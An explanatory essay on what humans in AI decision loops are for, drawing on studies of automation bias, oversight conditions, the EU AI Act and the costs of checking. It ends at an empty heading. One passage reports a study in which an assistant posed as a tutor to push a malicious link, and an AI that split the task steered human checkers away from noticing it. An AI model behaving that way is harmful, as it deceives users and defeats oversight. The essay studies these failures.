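# What a human in an AI decision loop is for: checking, deciding, approving, interpreting, building trust and bearing responsibility

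## Six jobs a person can have in a decision loop

In everyday usage, a human in the loop is a person who takes part in a decision that a computer system helps to make. The phrase is common wherever organisations hand part of a decision to software, including in cancer screening, hiring, weapons and welfare benefits. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points to over forty government policies that call for human oversight or involvement in such decisions, but adds that policymakers rarely say what role they want the person to play. The person might be there to catch the machine's mistakes, make the hard choices, give formal approval or take the blame, and someone can do one of these jobs well but fail at another.

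A decision loop is the sequence of steps that people and machines take to get from the facts of a case to a decision that takes effect. A person can have at least six jobs in it: checking, deciding, approving, interpreting, building trust and bearing responsibility.

### One claim, six jobs

In an invented case, a warehouse worker with epilepsy claims a disability benefit. He fills in a form, his neurologist sends a letter, and an AI system compares both with the benefit rules and recommends refusal. The file then goes to an official.

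The official reads the letter and finds that the neurologist wrote two seizures a month, but the system recorded two a year. She corrects the figure. Checking means looking for errors in the system's output and correcting them. It is not a structural role, which is a job that would still have a purpose if the system never made errors.

The system runs again and still recommends refusal, with the note "moderate impairment". The official has to work out what "moderate" means for a man who drives a forklift truck, and she later writes to him to explain the outcome. Both tasks are part of interpreting, which means working out what an output means in a particular case and giving the affected person reasons.

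Deciding is choosing what to do when the facts alone don't settle it. The rules in this example award the benefit to anyone who cannot reasonably be expected to work. Everyone now agrees on the facts about the seizures, the days lost to recovery and the good weeks in between. But medical records don't show how many lost days make it unreasonable to expect someone to work. The official has to settle that herself, and after some hesitation she decides to refuse the benefit.

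Approving means giving or refusing permission that a proposed action requires. The department may not send a refusal without an official's authorisation, so the letter cannot go out until she gives hers. Here the same person decides and approves, but the department could give the power of approval to a colleague who had not worked on the file.

The letter carries her name and a statement that she read the whole file. The claimant is disappointed, but he is more ready to accept a refusal from someone who looked at his case than from a program. Here the official is building trust, which means making people willing to rely on or accept a decision because a person took part in it. Eight months later a tribunal overturns the refusal, and the official has to explain herself to her manager. She was bearing responsibility all along, which means being the one who must answer for the outcome and can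 be blamed, sued, disciplined or removed.

Different people can do the six jobs. A call-centre worker can explain a refusal that she had no part in, and a minister can be responsible for ten thousand refusals without having read any of them. British law has long allowed machines to make decisions for which people remain responsible. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 permits the use of computers to make benefit decisions but presumes that humans are responsible for the operation of those computers.

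Real benefit systems divide these jobs very differently. At Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the AI has a smaller part than in the invented case. According to DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, a tool matches the medical conditions in online claims, and an agent uses the claim form to help decide who is eligible. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* quotes the department's assurance that agents do not "simply accept" the tool's result. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), a minister also rules out using AI "to replace human judgement" when the department determines or denies a payment. These assurances establish that a person takes part, but not whether the agent checks the tool's result, decides the claim afresh, or does some of each.

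Australia has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported, from an internal briefing, that a computer program would generate support plans for people on the National Disability Insurance Scheme and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The change was due from mid-2026, but in September *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (Weisenberger, 2026) described the algorithm as still planned and not yet validated. In aged care, human assessors must already accept the outcome that an assessment tool generates, according to a parliamentary submission by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS HTI). These assessors may well explain the result to an older person, but they cannot correct it or decide anything about it.

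### A gate and a switch

A person's position in the process is separate from the job she does there. The usual terms for position are "in the loop" and "on the loop". Because writers use them so loosely, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes to define both by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions without her by default, but she can intervene to prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares the first role to a gate, which the process cannot pass while it is closed, and the second to a switch, which can redirect a process that would otherwise continue.

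The difference shows when the official is off sick. She is in the loop if the refusals wait for her return, and on the loop if they go out at midnight as usual.

The older levels-of-automation scale ranks systems by how much they do alone. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale's ten levels run from level 1, where the computer offers no help and the human takes every decision and action, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and the human learns of it afterwards, if at all. *Human-AI communication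 for human-human communication* (2022) gives the example of automatic ground-collision avoidance in aircraft, which takes control if the pilot does not.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is one of nine on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it changes the human's causal role in kind, from a gate to a switch. In practice, the levels differ when the person does nothing. Suppose the system recommends a hundred refusals in a day and the official has time to read thirty. At level 5 the other seventy claimants wait, while at level 6 they receive refusals that nobody has read. The official may clear the level-5 backlog by rubber-stamping the seventy, which means accepting the recommendations as a formality without judging them. Those claimants then fare the same as they would at level 6, except that their letters carry her signature.

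Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also objects that the scale has only one dimension, so more automation has to mean less human control, although designers could aim for high levels of both. Single scales are still used because they are convenient. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where software developers draw the line on AI autonomy, uses a five-level version because one ordered scale makes very different tasks comparable. At its fourth level, the AI decides and acts but the developer can veto it, which puts the developer on the loop.

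An official whose signature is mandatory is in the loop, however routine the signing has become, because no decision can go out without it. If the process doesn't need her endorsement and she only monitors it, she is on the loop. She would stop a bad decision, but when she doesn't step in, her watching doesn't affect the outcome. When she does step in, that outcome depends on her, so her position briefly resembles that of an official in the loop, who is necessary to every outcome.

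The answer also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the same driver is in the loop for lanes and on the loop for routes. A benefits department could pay successful claims automatically and send only refusals to an official to sign. The official would have no part in awards, so the statement that the department keeps "a human in the loop" would be true only of refusals.

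A person on the loop can act at different times. Baum and Laux call involvement during the process synchronous. For example, the official monitors the queue of refusals and withdraws one before it is sent. Involvement counts as synchronous if she can act before the decision takes effect, so a weekly review of decisions that the department has not yet released qualifies. Involvement after the decision is asynchronous. The official reads last month's refusals, finds that the system undercounts seizures and has the settings changed, which helps later claimants but not the man who already has his letter. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses these terms and classifies its own study, of people who review a system periodically, as asynchronous.

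In anticipatory involvement, the official sets limits before the decision, for instance that the system may never recommend refusal when a specialist's report is missing. This is narrower than design in general, which also constrains what a system will later do, because someone sets the limits for a particular place of use while the system is in service and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. Baum and Laux expect this mode to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to review each step. However, the person no longer judges individual cases, and only involvement during the process can change the claim at hand.

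Approving, in the strict sense, needs a gate. Checking can happen at a gate or a switch, and at different times. A person can explain a decision or answer for it without being at either. Much of the recent literature on "human oversight" is about something close to checking alone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as a safety layer that is effective when it reduces the frequency and severity of harms. Baum and Laux reserve the term for a person on the loop who has systematic preparation and a real capacity to monitor and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. On their account, an official who clicks "approve" on every file is in the loop but does not provide oversight.

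The same official may hold both positions, and small offices may have nobody else. She then supervises a process she takes part in. She knows it well as a result, but she loses critical distance and is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it. Baum and Laux suggest having an independent reviewer at a higher level look for patterns across many claims, or designing the official's screen to show where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They do not think either measure removes the tension.

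### Nine reasons to want a person there

Crootof and colleagues take a lawmaker's perspective and identify nine roles, or reasons for including a person in an algorithmic decision. They define a "human in the loop" as anyone involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm. This includes people whom Baum and Laux would place on the loop, as well as people who achieve nothing. They present the list as illustrative, and one person can fill several roles at once.

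Corrective roles are meant to make the system more accurate. The simplest is catching plain errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to garnish their wages without human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of its findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, the figure was still 44 per cent. A person can also correct for circumstances the system doesn't account for. A medical risk estimate may assume that blood transfusions are available, and the physician may know that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. Finally, a person can correct for bias when an output accurately reflects its data but reproduces a pattern that runs against social values.

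A person in a resilience role takes over when the system fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive. The justificatory role is to give reasons for a decision so that the people it affects can accept or contest it. The dignitary role is to protect those people from being treated as mere objects or bundles of data. The accountability role is to make sure someone is answerable for the result, although that person may have had no real power over it.

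The other roles have less to do with the quality of the decision. A stand-in shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not the measure works. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins. A friction role exists to slow the system down, as when a regulator requires human approval of individual trades in high-frequency trading. A "warm body" is there to preserve a human job. An interface role links the system to its users. For example, a tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result.

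| Role | Nearest of the six jobs | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Checking, interpreting, deciding | Good, but the role covers three different jobs |
| Resilience | Checking | Partial: noticing a breakdown is checking, taking over the work is not |
| Justificatory | Interpreting, building trust | Good |
| Dignitary | Interpreting, deciding | Partial: depends on what dignity requires |
| Accountability | Bearing responsibility | Good |
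| Stand-in | None | The person's presence is the whole point |
| Friction | None | Approval may cause the delay, but the delay is the point |
| "Warm body" | None | The role serves the worker, not the decision |
| Interface | Interpreting | Partial: explaining results is interpreting, typing in data is not |

The stand-in, friction and "warm body" roles fit none of the six jobs because they do not require the person to do anything in particular with the claim. A timer that held each refusal for three days would provide friction as well as an official could. An official whose role was simply to be employed could not do it badly, because having the job would be enough.

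The argument from dignity has a weaker and a stronger version, and the six jobs cover only the weaker one. In that version, a human makes the process less objectifying by doing something useful, such as hearing the claimant's circumstances or letting him contest the result. In the stronger version, the decision-maker's humanity is itself a form of respect. This may look like building trust, but trust depends on how the claimant reacts, and respect of this kind would be due even to a claimant who preferred the machine.

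Deciding and approving also have no role of their own among the nine. Approving is a power that lawmakers usually grant for another purpose, such as catching errors or assigning responsibility. Deciding is the more serious omission. Crootof and colleagues place much of it under correction, as when a judge departs from a sentencing guideline that leaves out a mitigating fact. They acknowledge that an accurate decision can be hard to define. But where the rules allow more than one answer, as they did on the claimant's lost working days, calling the official's choice a correction implies that the machine's answer was wrong, when it may not have been.

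### What the person is for

Each job calls for different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who justifies the result needs to understand how the machine reached it but doesn't need the power to change it, and a person who is there to bear liability may need no power at all. A department that doesn't name the job can't know whether its official needs more time, access to the system's workings or the authority to say no.

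Vagueness about the human's role can also benefit some people and organisations. Professionals who want to keep their posts have an incentive to argue that they catch errors, and Crootof and colleagues warn that a legislature that accepts this argument may never consider requiring better software instead. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes how organisations that deploy AI can use an unspecified "human in the loop" to sidestep accountability. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux pointed to studies in which people trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop, and added that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. An official who fails at checking can therefore still build trust, and her presence can hide the failure.

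Suppose she changes ten of the system's five hundred recommendations in one month. If her job is checking, that number means little until someone finds out how many of the five hundred were wrong. She may have caught every error if there were ten, but at most one in ten if there were a hundred. If her job is approving, her manager should ask whether she gave permission only when the conditions for it were met. If her job is interpreting, he would have to read her letters to judge her work. If the department never settled which of these jobs it wanted her to do, he can call the same ten changes a success or a failure, and nobody can show that he is wrong.

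## Checking: finding the machine's errors

To judge how well an official checks, her manager needs both her catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that she finds and corrects, and her number of false overrides, which are correct outputs that she changes. Suppose 50 of the system's 500 recommendations are wrong. She corrects 30 of them, a catch rate of 60 per cent, but also changes 12 recommendations that were right. The department ends up with 32 wrong decisions instead of 50. With 40 false overrides it would have ended up with 60, and claimants as a group would have fared better without her.

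Ordinary records don't show either measure, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Researchers instead use cases whose correct answers they already know and make the AI wrong about some of them. A department could do something similar by slipping files with known errors into the official's queue.

### Facts, rules and bias

In the invented benefit claim, the system had recorded two seizures a year instead of two a month. Anyone who reads the neurologist's letter can find an error like that.

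It is harder to notice that a general rule doesn't fit the case. The system might treat seizures during sleep as no obstacle to work. That may be reasonable for most claimants, but not for a man whose seizures leave him too exhausted to drive a forklift truck the next morning. Every fact on the screen would be correct, so the official could catch the error only by knowing something about him that the rule leaves out.

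Bias may not be visible in any single file. If the system is slightly harsher on claimants whose doctors write short letters, each refusal can still look sensible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care and used their past health costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients tended to have lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few of them, and a doctor looking at one patient's score had no way to see this. When researchers simulated a version that measured illness directly, the proportion of Black patients identified for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

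The same is true of a system that performs badly. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation, of 38,455 hospital stays, found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time. Because an official usually has only one case to look at, a department that wants someone to find bias or general unreliability has to give that person many cases to compare.

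### What a checker needs

A checker needs evidence that doesn't come from the system, the competence to judge it, enough time, and the power to change the result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list of what a person needs to reduce the risks of an AI system. She needs causal power, meaning that her actions can change the system or its effects, which a disconnected stop button wouldn't let her do. She also needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and what would avert it. She needs the self-control to choose an action and carry it through, which is difficult if she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks.

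On this account, competence affects the other conditions and is not a separate one. An experienced physician, for example, has better epistemic access than a novice when a diagnosis is wrong. Lack of time can also affect more than one condition, because the checker knows less about the case and, in an extreme situation, may be unable to override the machine in time.

The condition about intentions matters because the official might have the letter, the training and the time, and still leave the error uncorrected. Suppose she must file a report whenever she overrides the system but not when she accepts its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who doubt they could justify an override may let the output stand.

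*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with narrower approaches, such as focusing on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI graded badly.

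A lack of power can be just as discouraging. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight university tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students, with each tutor reviewing at least five a week. They identified poor behaviour and wrote feedback, but the lecturer withheld it to assess its quality, and the team updated the assistant only once. Changes to the tutors' interface made the work more interesting, but the tutors still doubted whether their feedback made any difference.

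European law has its own list of requirements. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", the design must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

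- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26(2) adds that overseers need the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

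Most of this fits Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Overriding and stopping require causal power, and understanding the system and its output is part of epistemic access. Little in the text corresponds directly to their condition of fitting intentions. They point out that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. In the benefit claim the mistake was in the input, so an official who understood the output perfectly could still have missed it. Neither article mentions time, unless "support" covers it.

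These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. The leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope, reports that the date for high-risk systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028.

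### When the machine is wrong

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) is the most direct recent test of checking. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with an AI recommendation, and the physicians had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate in validation.

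The researchers then made the AI worse in stages. It was correct on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In that final block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.45 per cent in the first block to 58.33 per cent in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. Nine of its ten recommendations were correct, so a score of about eight out of ten means that the average physician overrode one or two correct ones. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians' accuracy was also the share of the AI's errors they caught. Tossing a coin would have caught about 50 per cent.

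Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. After the experiment, six people (12.5 per cent) mentioned it. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 per cent did.

Half the physicians had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. This technique, known as cognitive forcing, is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, and Sterz and colleagues had mentioned it as a possible remedy. The researchers expected it to help, but in the last block the physicians who judged first scored 52.08 per cent, against 64.58 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

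The physicians' unaided first answers did not become less accurate over the session, so they must have abandoned some correct answers after seeing the AI's. They also lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the advertised accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

The study proposes two standards for successful oversight: the physician and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the physician alone. The physicians failed the first standard in the first block and the second in the three later blocks. The setting was artificial, since the physicians had no patient to examine and the AI broke down quickly and in a fixed order. The mismatched images may also have affected the final score. But tiredness and competing demands in a hospital would probably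 make a failing system harder to spot.

Lay people had similar trouble in Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The researchers showed 46 paid raters questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, along with the model's two most likely answers and short explanations. On the 122 test questions, the raters adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0 per cent of the time when it was correct and 61.0 per cent when it was wrong, so they could only partly tell good suggestions from bad ones.

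To catch an error, raters had to give the right answer as well as reject the AI's wrong suggestion, and those who rejected it were right only 28.9 per cent of the time. The questions were also hard. Without any help, people correctly answered 19.3 per cent of the ones the AI got wrong, so the low catch rate partly reflects what the raters didn't know.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had already seen experts follow bad suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The supposed AI system suggested the correct category for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested an incorrect category for 12 of the other 40. The table converts the results of all three experiments into the two measures of checking.

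| Checkers and task | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, last block of heart sounds | 58.3% | No correct outputs |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 45.5% | 17.7% |
| Lay raters, difficult questions | 24.6% | 39.1% |

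The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each heart sound had two possible answers and the other tasks usually had more. In the mammography experiment, experience more than doubled the catch rate but made little difference to false overrides.

Sánchez warns against applying the mammography figures to real clinics. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but not how often this happens at work.

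In a later study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The AI can evidently mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer, as well as by flagging something wrongly.

Experience was more protective in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3 per cent of readings, compared with 63.3 per cent without the AI. The very experienced readers did so equally often with or without it.

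Training is a less certain defence. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped. Even so, the result is a problem for a law under which overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias, because people can know about the tendency and still give in to it.

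Wrong advice from humans may cause the same problem. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone. The same researchers studied newer, generative systems in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents searched and read the literature, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two, compared with a shortfall of 0.23 in the 2024 paper.

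Only 171 of the newer results included a test of the AI alone, and the experiments varied widely. Many did not involve checking at all, so the average does not measure what a checker contributes. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that adding a person to a capable AI system will normally improve its results.

### Losing an independent view

A checker can lose her independence before she makes any mistake. Baum and Laux distinguish complementary work with an AI system, in which a person could in principle reach the same judgement by other means, from hybrid work, in which her judgement depends on how the system represents the case. In their example, a clinician who has long supervised an early-warning system in intensive care has learned to recognise danger in the patterns that the system's models pick out. She can still override an alert, but if the models miss a type of patient,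 she may have learned to miss it too.

The loss can be more immediate when the system prepares the checker's material. Suppose the benefit official sees only a summary listing "two seizures a year" and a recommendation to refuse. The two agree because they contain the same mistake. She won't find it by reading them carefully, but she would if she glanced at the neurologist's letter.

Xu and colleagues found an extreme case of this. In one version of their experiment, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, sent people the ones it was unsure about, and assembled a final answer. Some questions were about whether an AI assistant in a recorded conversation was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, the assistant posed as a tutor and tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the task into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about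 the tutor's behaviour. The final answers were wrong for every deception item in the test, though there were few of them.

Using a second AI to check the first doesn't restore independence if both have the same weaknesses. People hired to check AI output can also hand the work to an AI without their employer's knowledge. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

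A checker who also makes the decision has a different difficulty. Once the benefit official accepts the recommendation to refuse, any error in it is also an error in her own decision, and she has to reopen a file she has finished to look for it.

A human overseer's duties may conflict. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the AI's ranking. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she can't fully do both.

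The independent reviewer whom Baum and Laux recommend would have no such conflict. Someone who looks at many claims together could also notice errors like the sepsis model's. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, using tools that track results across many patients, may be better placed than a busy physician to notice that a system is failing.

### Checks that work

Defenders of human checking can reply that these experiments mostly show what happens when the check is badly designed. Their best evidence is the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews in detail. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

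The trial also found no sign of two problems that the smaller studies give reason to fear. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so radiologists using AI did not appear to be accepting too many false flags and alarming more healthy women. Cancers surfaced between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI should have been higher if radiologists had stopped looking wherever the AI flagged nothing.

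MASAI still doesn't give a catch rate, because it compared radiologists supported by AI with radiologists working without it and had no group in which the AI worked alone. Some of the benefit must have come from the AI pointing out cancers that people would have missed, and the trial can't separate this from the benefit of people correcting the AI. It is therefore strong evidence for using AI and radiologists together, but weaker evidence that the human check contributes to the benefit.

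More direct evidence exists on a smaller scale. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people identified automated errors, including a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores. Even in the heart-sound experiment, the physicians did better than the AI in the three blocks where it performed badly.

Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check the AI's output explains much of the difference between good and bad results. In breast screening, the AI marks a place on an image, and the radiologist can look at it. When a language model proposes a diagnosis for a complicated case, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on such cases, those who couldn't scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. Nobody has tested this explanation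 directly, but it fits what Xu and colleagues found when they read individual answers. Suggestions helped when they directed people to the relevant part of a long text, and did harm when they were tedious to check.

Designers can also choose which cases to send to the checker. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that will contain the correct one with a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis also found better results in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task, although that comparison can't show that dividing the task caused them.

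A benefits department could apply this to the seizure count by showing the official the line in the neurologist's letter where the system found the number. She could compare the two in a few seconds. There is no such line for "moderate impairment", so to check that she would have to read the file and assess the man's ability to work herself.

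## How reliability changes the value of a check

As an AI system improves, a checker has fewer errors to find but just as many chances to make a correct output wrong. At some point, the check adds more errors than it removes.

Suppose the system handles N claims. Its error rate is p, the official's catch rate is d, and her false-override rate is f. The system produces Np wrong outputs, and she corrects a share d of them. It also produces N(1 − p) correct outputs, and she spoils a share f of those. The number of errors she removes, after subtracting the ones she adds, is

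N[pd − (1 − p)f].

The table applies this to 10,000 claims and an official who catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct outputs.

| Error rate | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Effect of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 420 fewer errors |
| 3.2% | 323 | 194 | 194 | None |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 138 more errors |

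The official is equally good at her job in all three rows. Checking breaks even when pd = (1 − p)f, or p = f/(d + f), which is about 3.2 per cent here. When f is much smaller than d, this is close to f/d, so halving her false override rate lowers the break-even point about as much as doubling her catch rate. If she wrongly changed only one correct output in 500, checking would reduce errors as long as the AI's error rate was above about 0.3 per cent.

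The checkers in the experiments described earlier would break even at much higher error rates. Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists would improve on an AI only if it was wrong more than 28 per cent of the time. For Xu and colleagues' lay raters, the figure is 61 per cent. People may well override a better system less often, but those experiments give no reason to assume that a typical checker's f is as low as 2 per cent.

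### Rare errors that are worth looking for

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. A fuller calculation needs the harm done by an uncorrected error (H), the harm done by a false override (K) and the cost of reviewing one case (c). The benefit of checking a case is then

pdH − (1 − p)fK − c,

and checking breaks even when p = (fK + c)/(dH + fK).

Suppose an AI system writes a hospital's prescriptions and one in 10,000 contains a fatal overdose. A pharmacist who reviews them would catch 60 per cent of the overdoses but wrongly delay 2 per cent of the correct prescriptions. Each review costs £5, and the hospital values a life at £2 million and a delay at £50. For every 10,000 prescriptions she checks, she prevents 0.6 deaths on average and causes 200 needless delays. The delays far outnumber the deaths prevented, but she prevents £1.2 million of harm at a cost of about £60,000. Checking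 would be worth the money until fatal errors became rarer than one in 200,000.

Even if the pharmacist caught only one overdose in ten, the check would prevent £200,000 of harm, which is more than it costs. It would break even at a catch rate of about 3 per cent. But the hospital may not need a pharmacist for this, because a program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit might catch the same overdoses for less.

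### Why the catch rate falls

Both calculations hold d constant while p changes. In practice, a checker's catch rate is likely to fall as errors become rarer, partly because people are bad at noticing things they seldom see. In an experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

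A person who has become slow to report errors will probably make fewer false overrides too, so her total accuracy may hold steady while her catch rate falls. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute that found a similar trade-off. In the study, 416 people judged AI answers, some with help from an AI assistant. People working alone were right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 61.7 or 64.5 per cent for people using one of two assistants. But where the AI was wrong, assistance cut the catch rate from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. People with assistance did better where the AI was right, which hid the loss in the average. This trade-off would be bad for the pharmacist, because one missed overdose does more harm than thousands of delays.

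Checkers also have less reason to make an effort when the AI is more reliable. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a worker who weighs the benefit of effort against the burden. The worker makes less effort as the AI becomes more proficient, and none above a threshold. Some workers may stop much earlier than others. In another model, from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), small differences in people's ability to check lead to sharply different checking behaviour.

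Finally, people lose skills that they don't practise. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Monitoring gives an operator little practice at doing the work, but handling a breakdown is likely to take more skill than normal operation. A more reliable machine fails less often, so the operator gets even less practice for the failures she still has to handle.

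*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

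Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They want developers and employers to design for the overseer's needs as seriously as for the AI's capability.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much practice people need to maintain their skill. It assumes that they learn from cases in which the AI fails and lose skill steadily the rest of the time. If φ is the rate of learning, γ the rate of skill loss and π the AI's failure rate, the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is γ/(φπ + γ). If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must work on half the cases when the AI fails in 10 per cent of them, and on 91 per cent when it fails in 1 per cent. The paper reaches a similar figure for a radiology department, where radiologists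 would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from the machine.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. The paper also considers the case where people learn something from actively checking correct outputs. If they learn a tenth as much this way as from a failure, the 91 per cent in the example drops to 48. The model has not been fitted to measured skill loss, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

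### The sleeping recruiters

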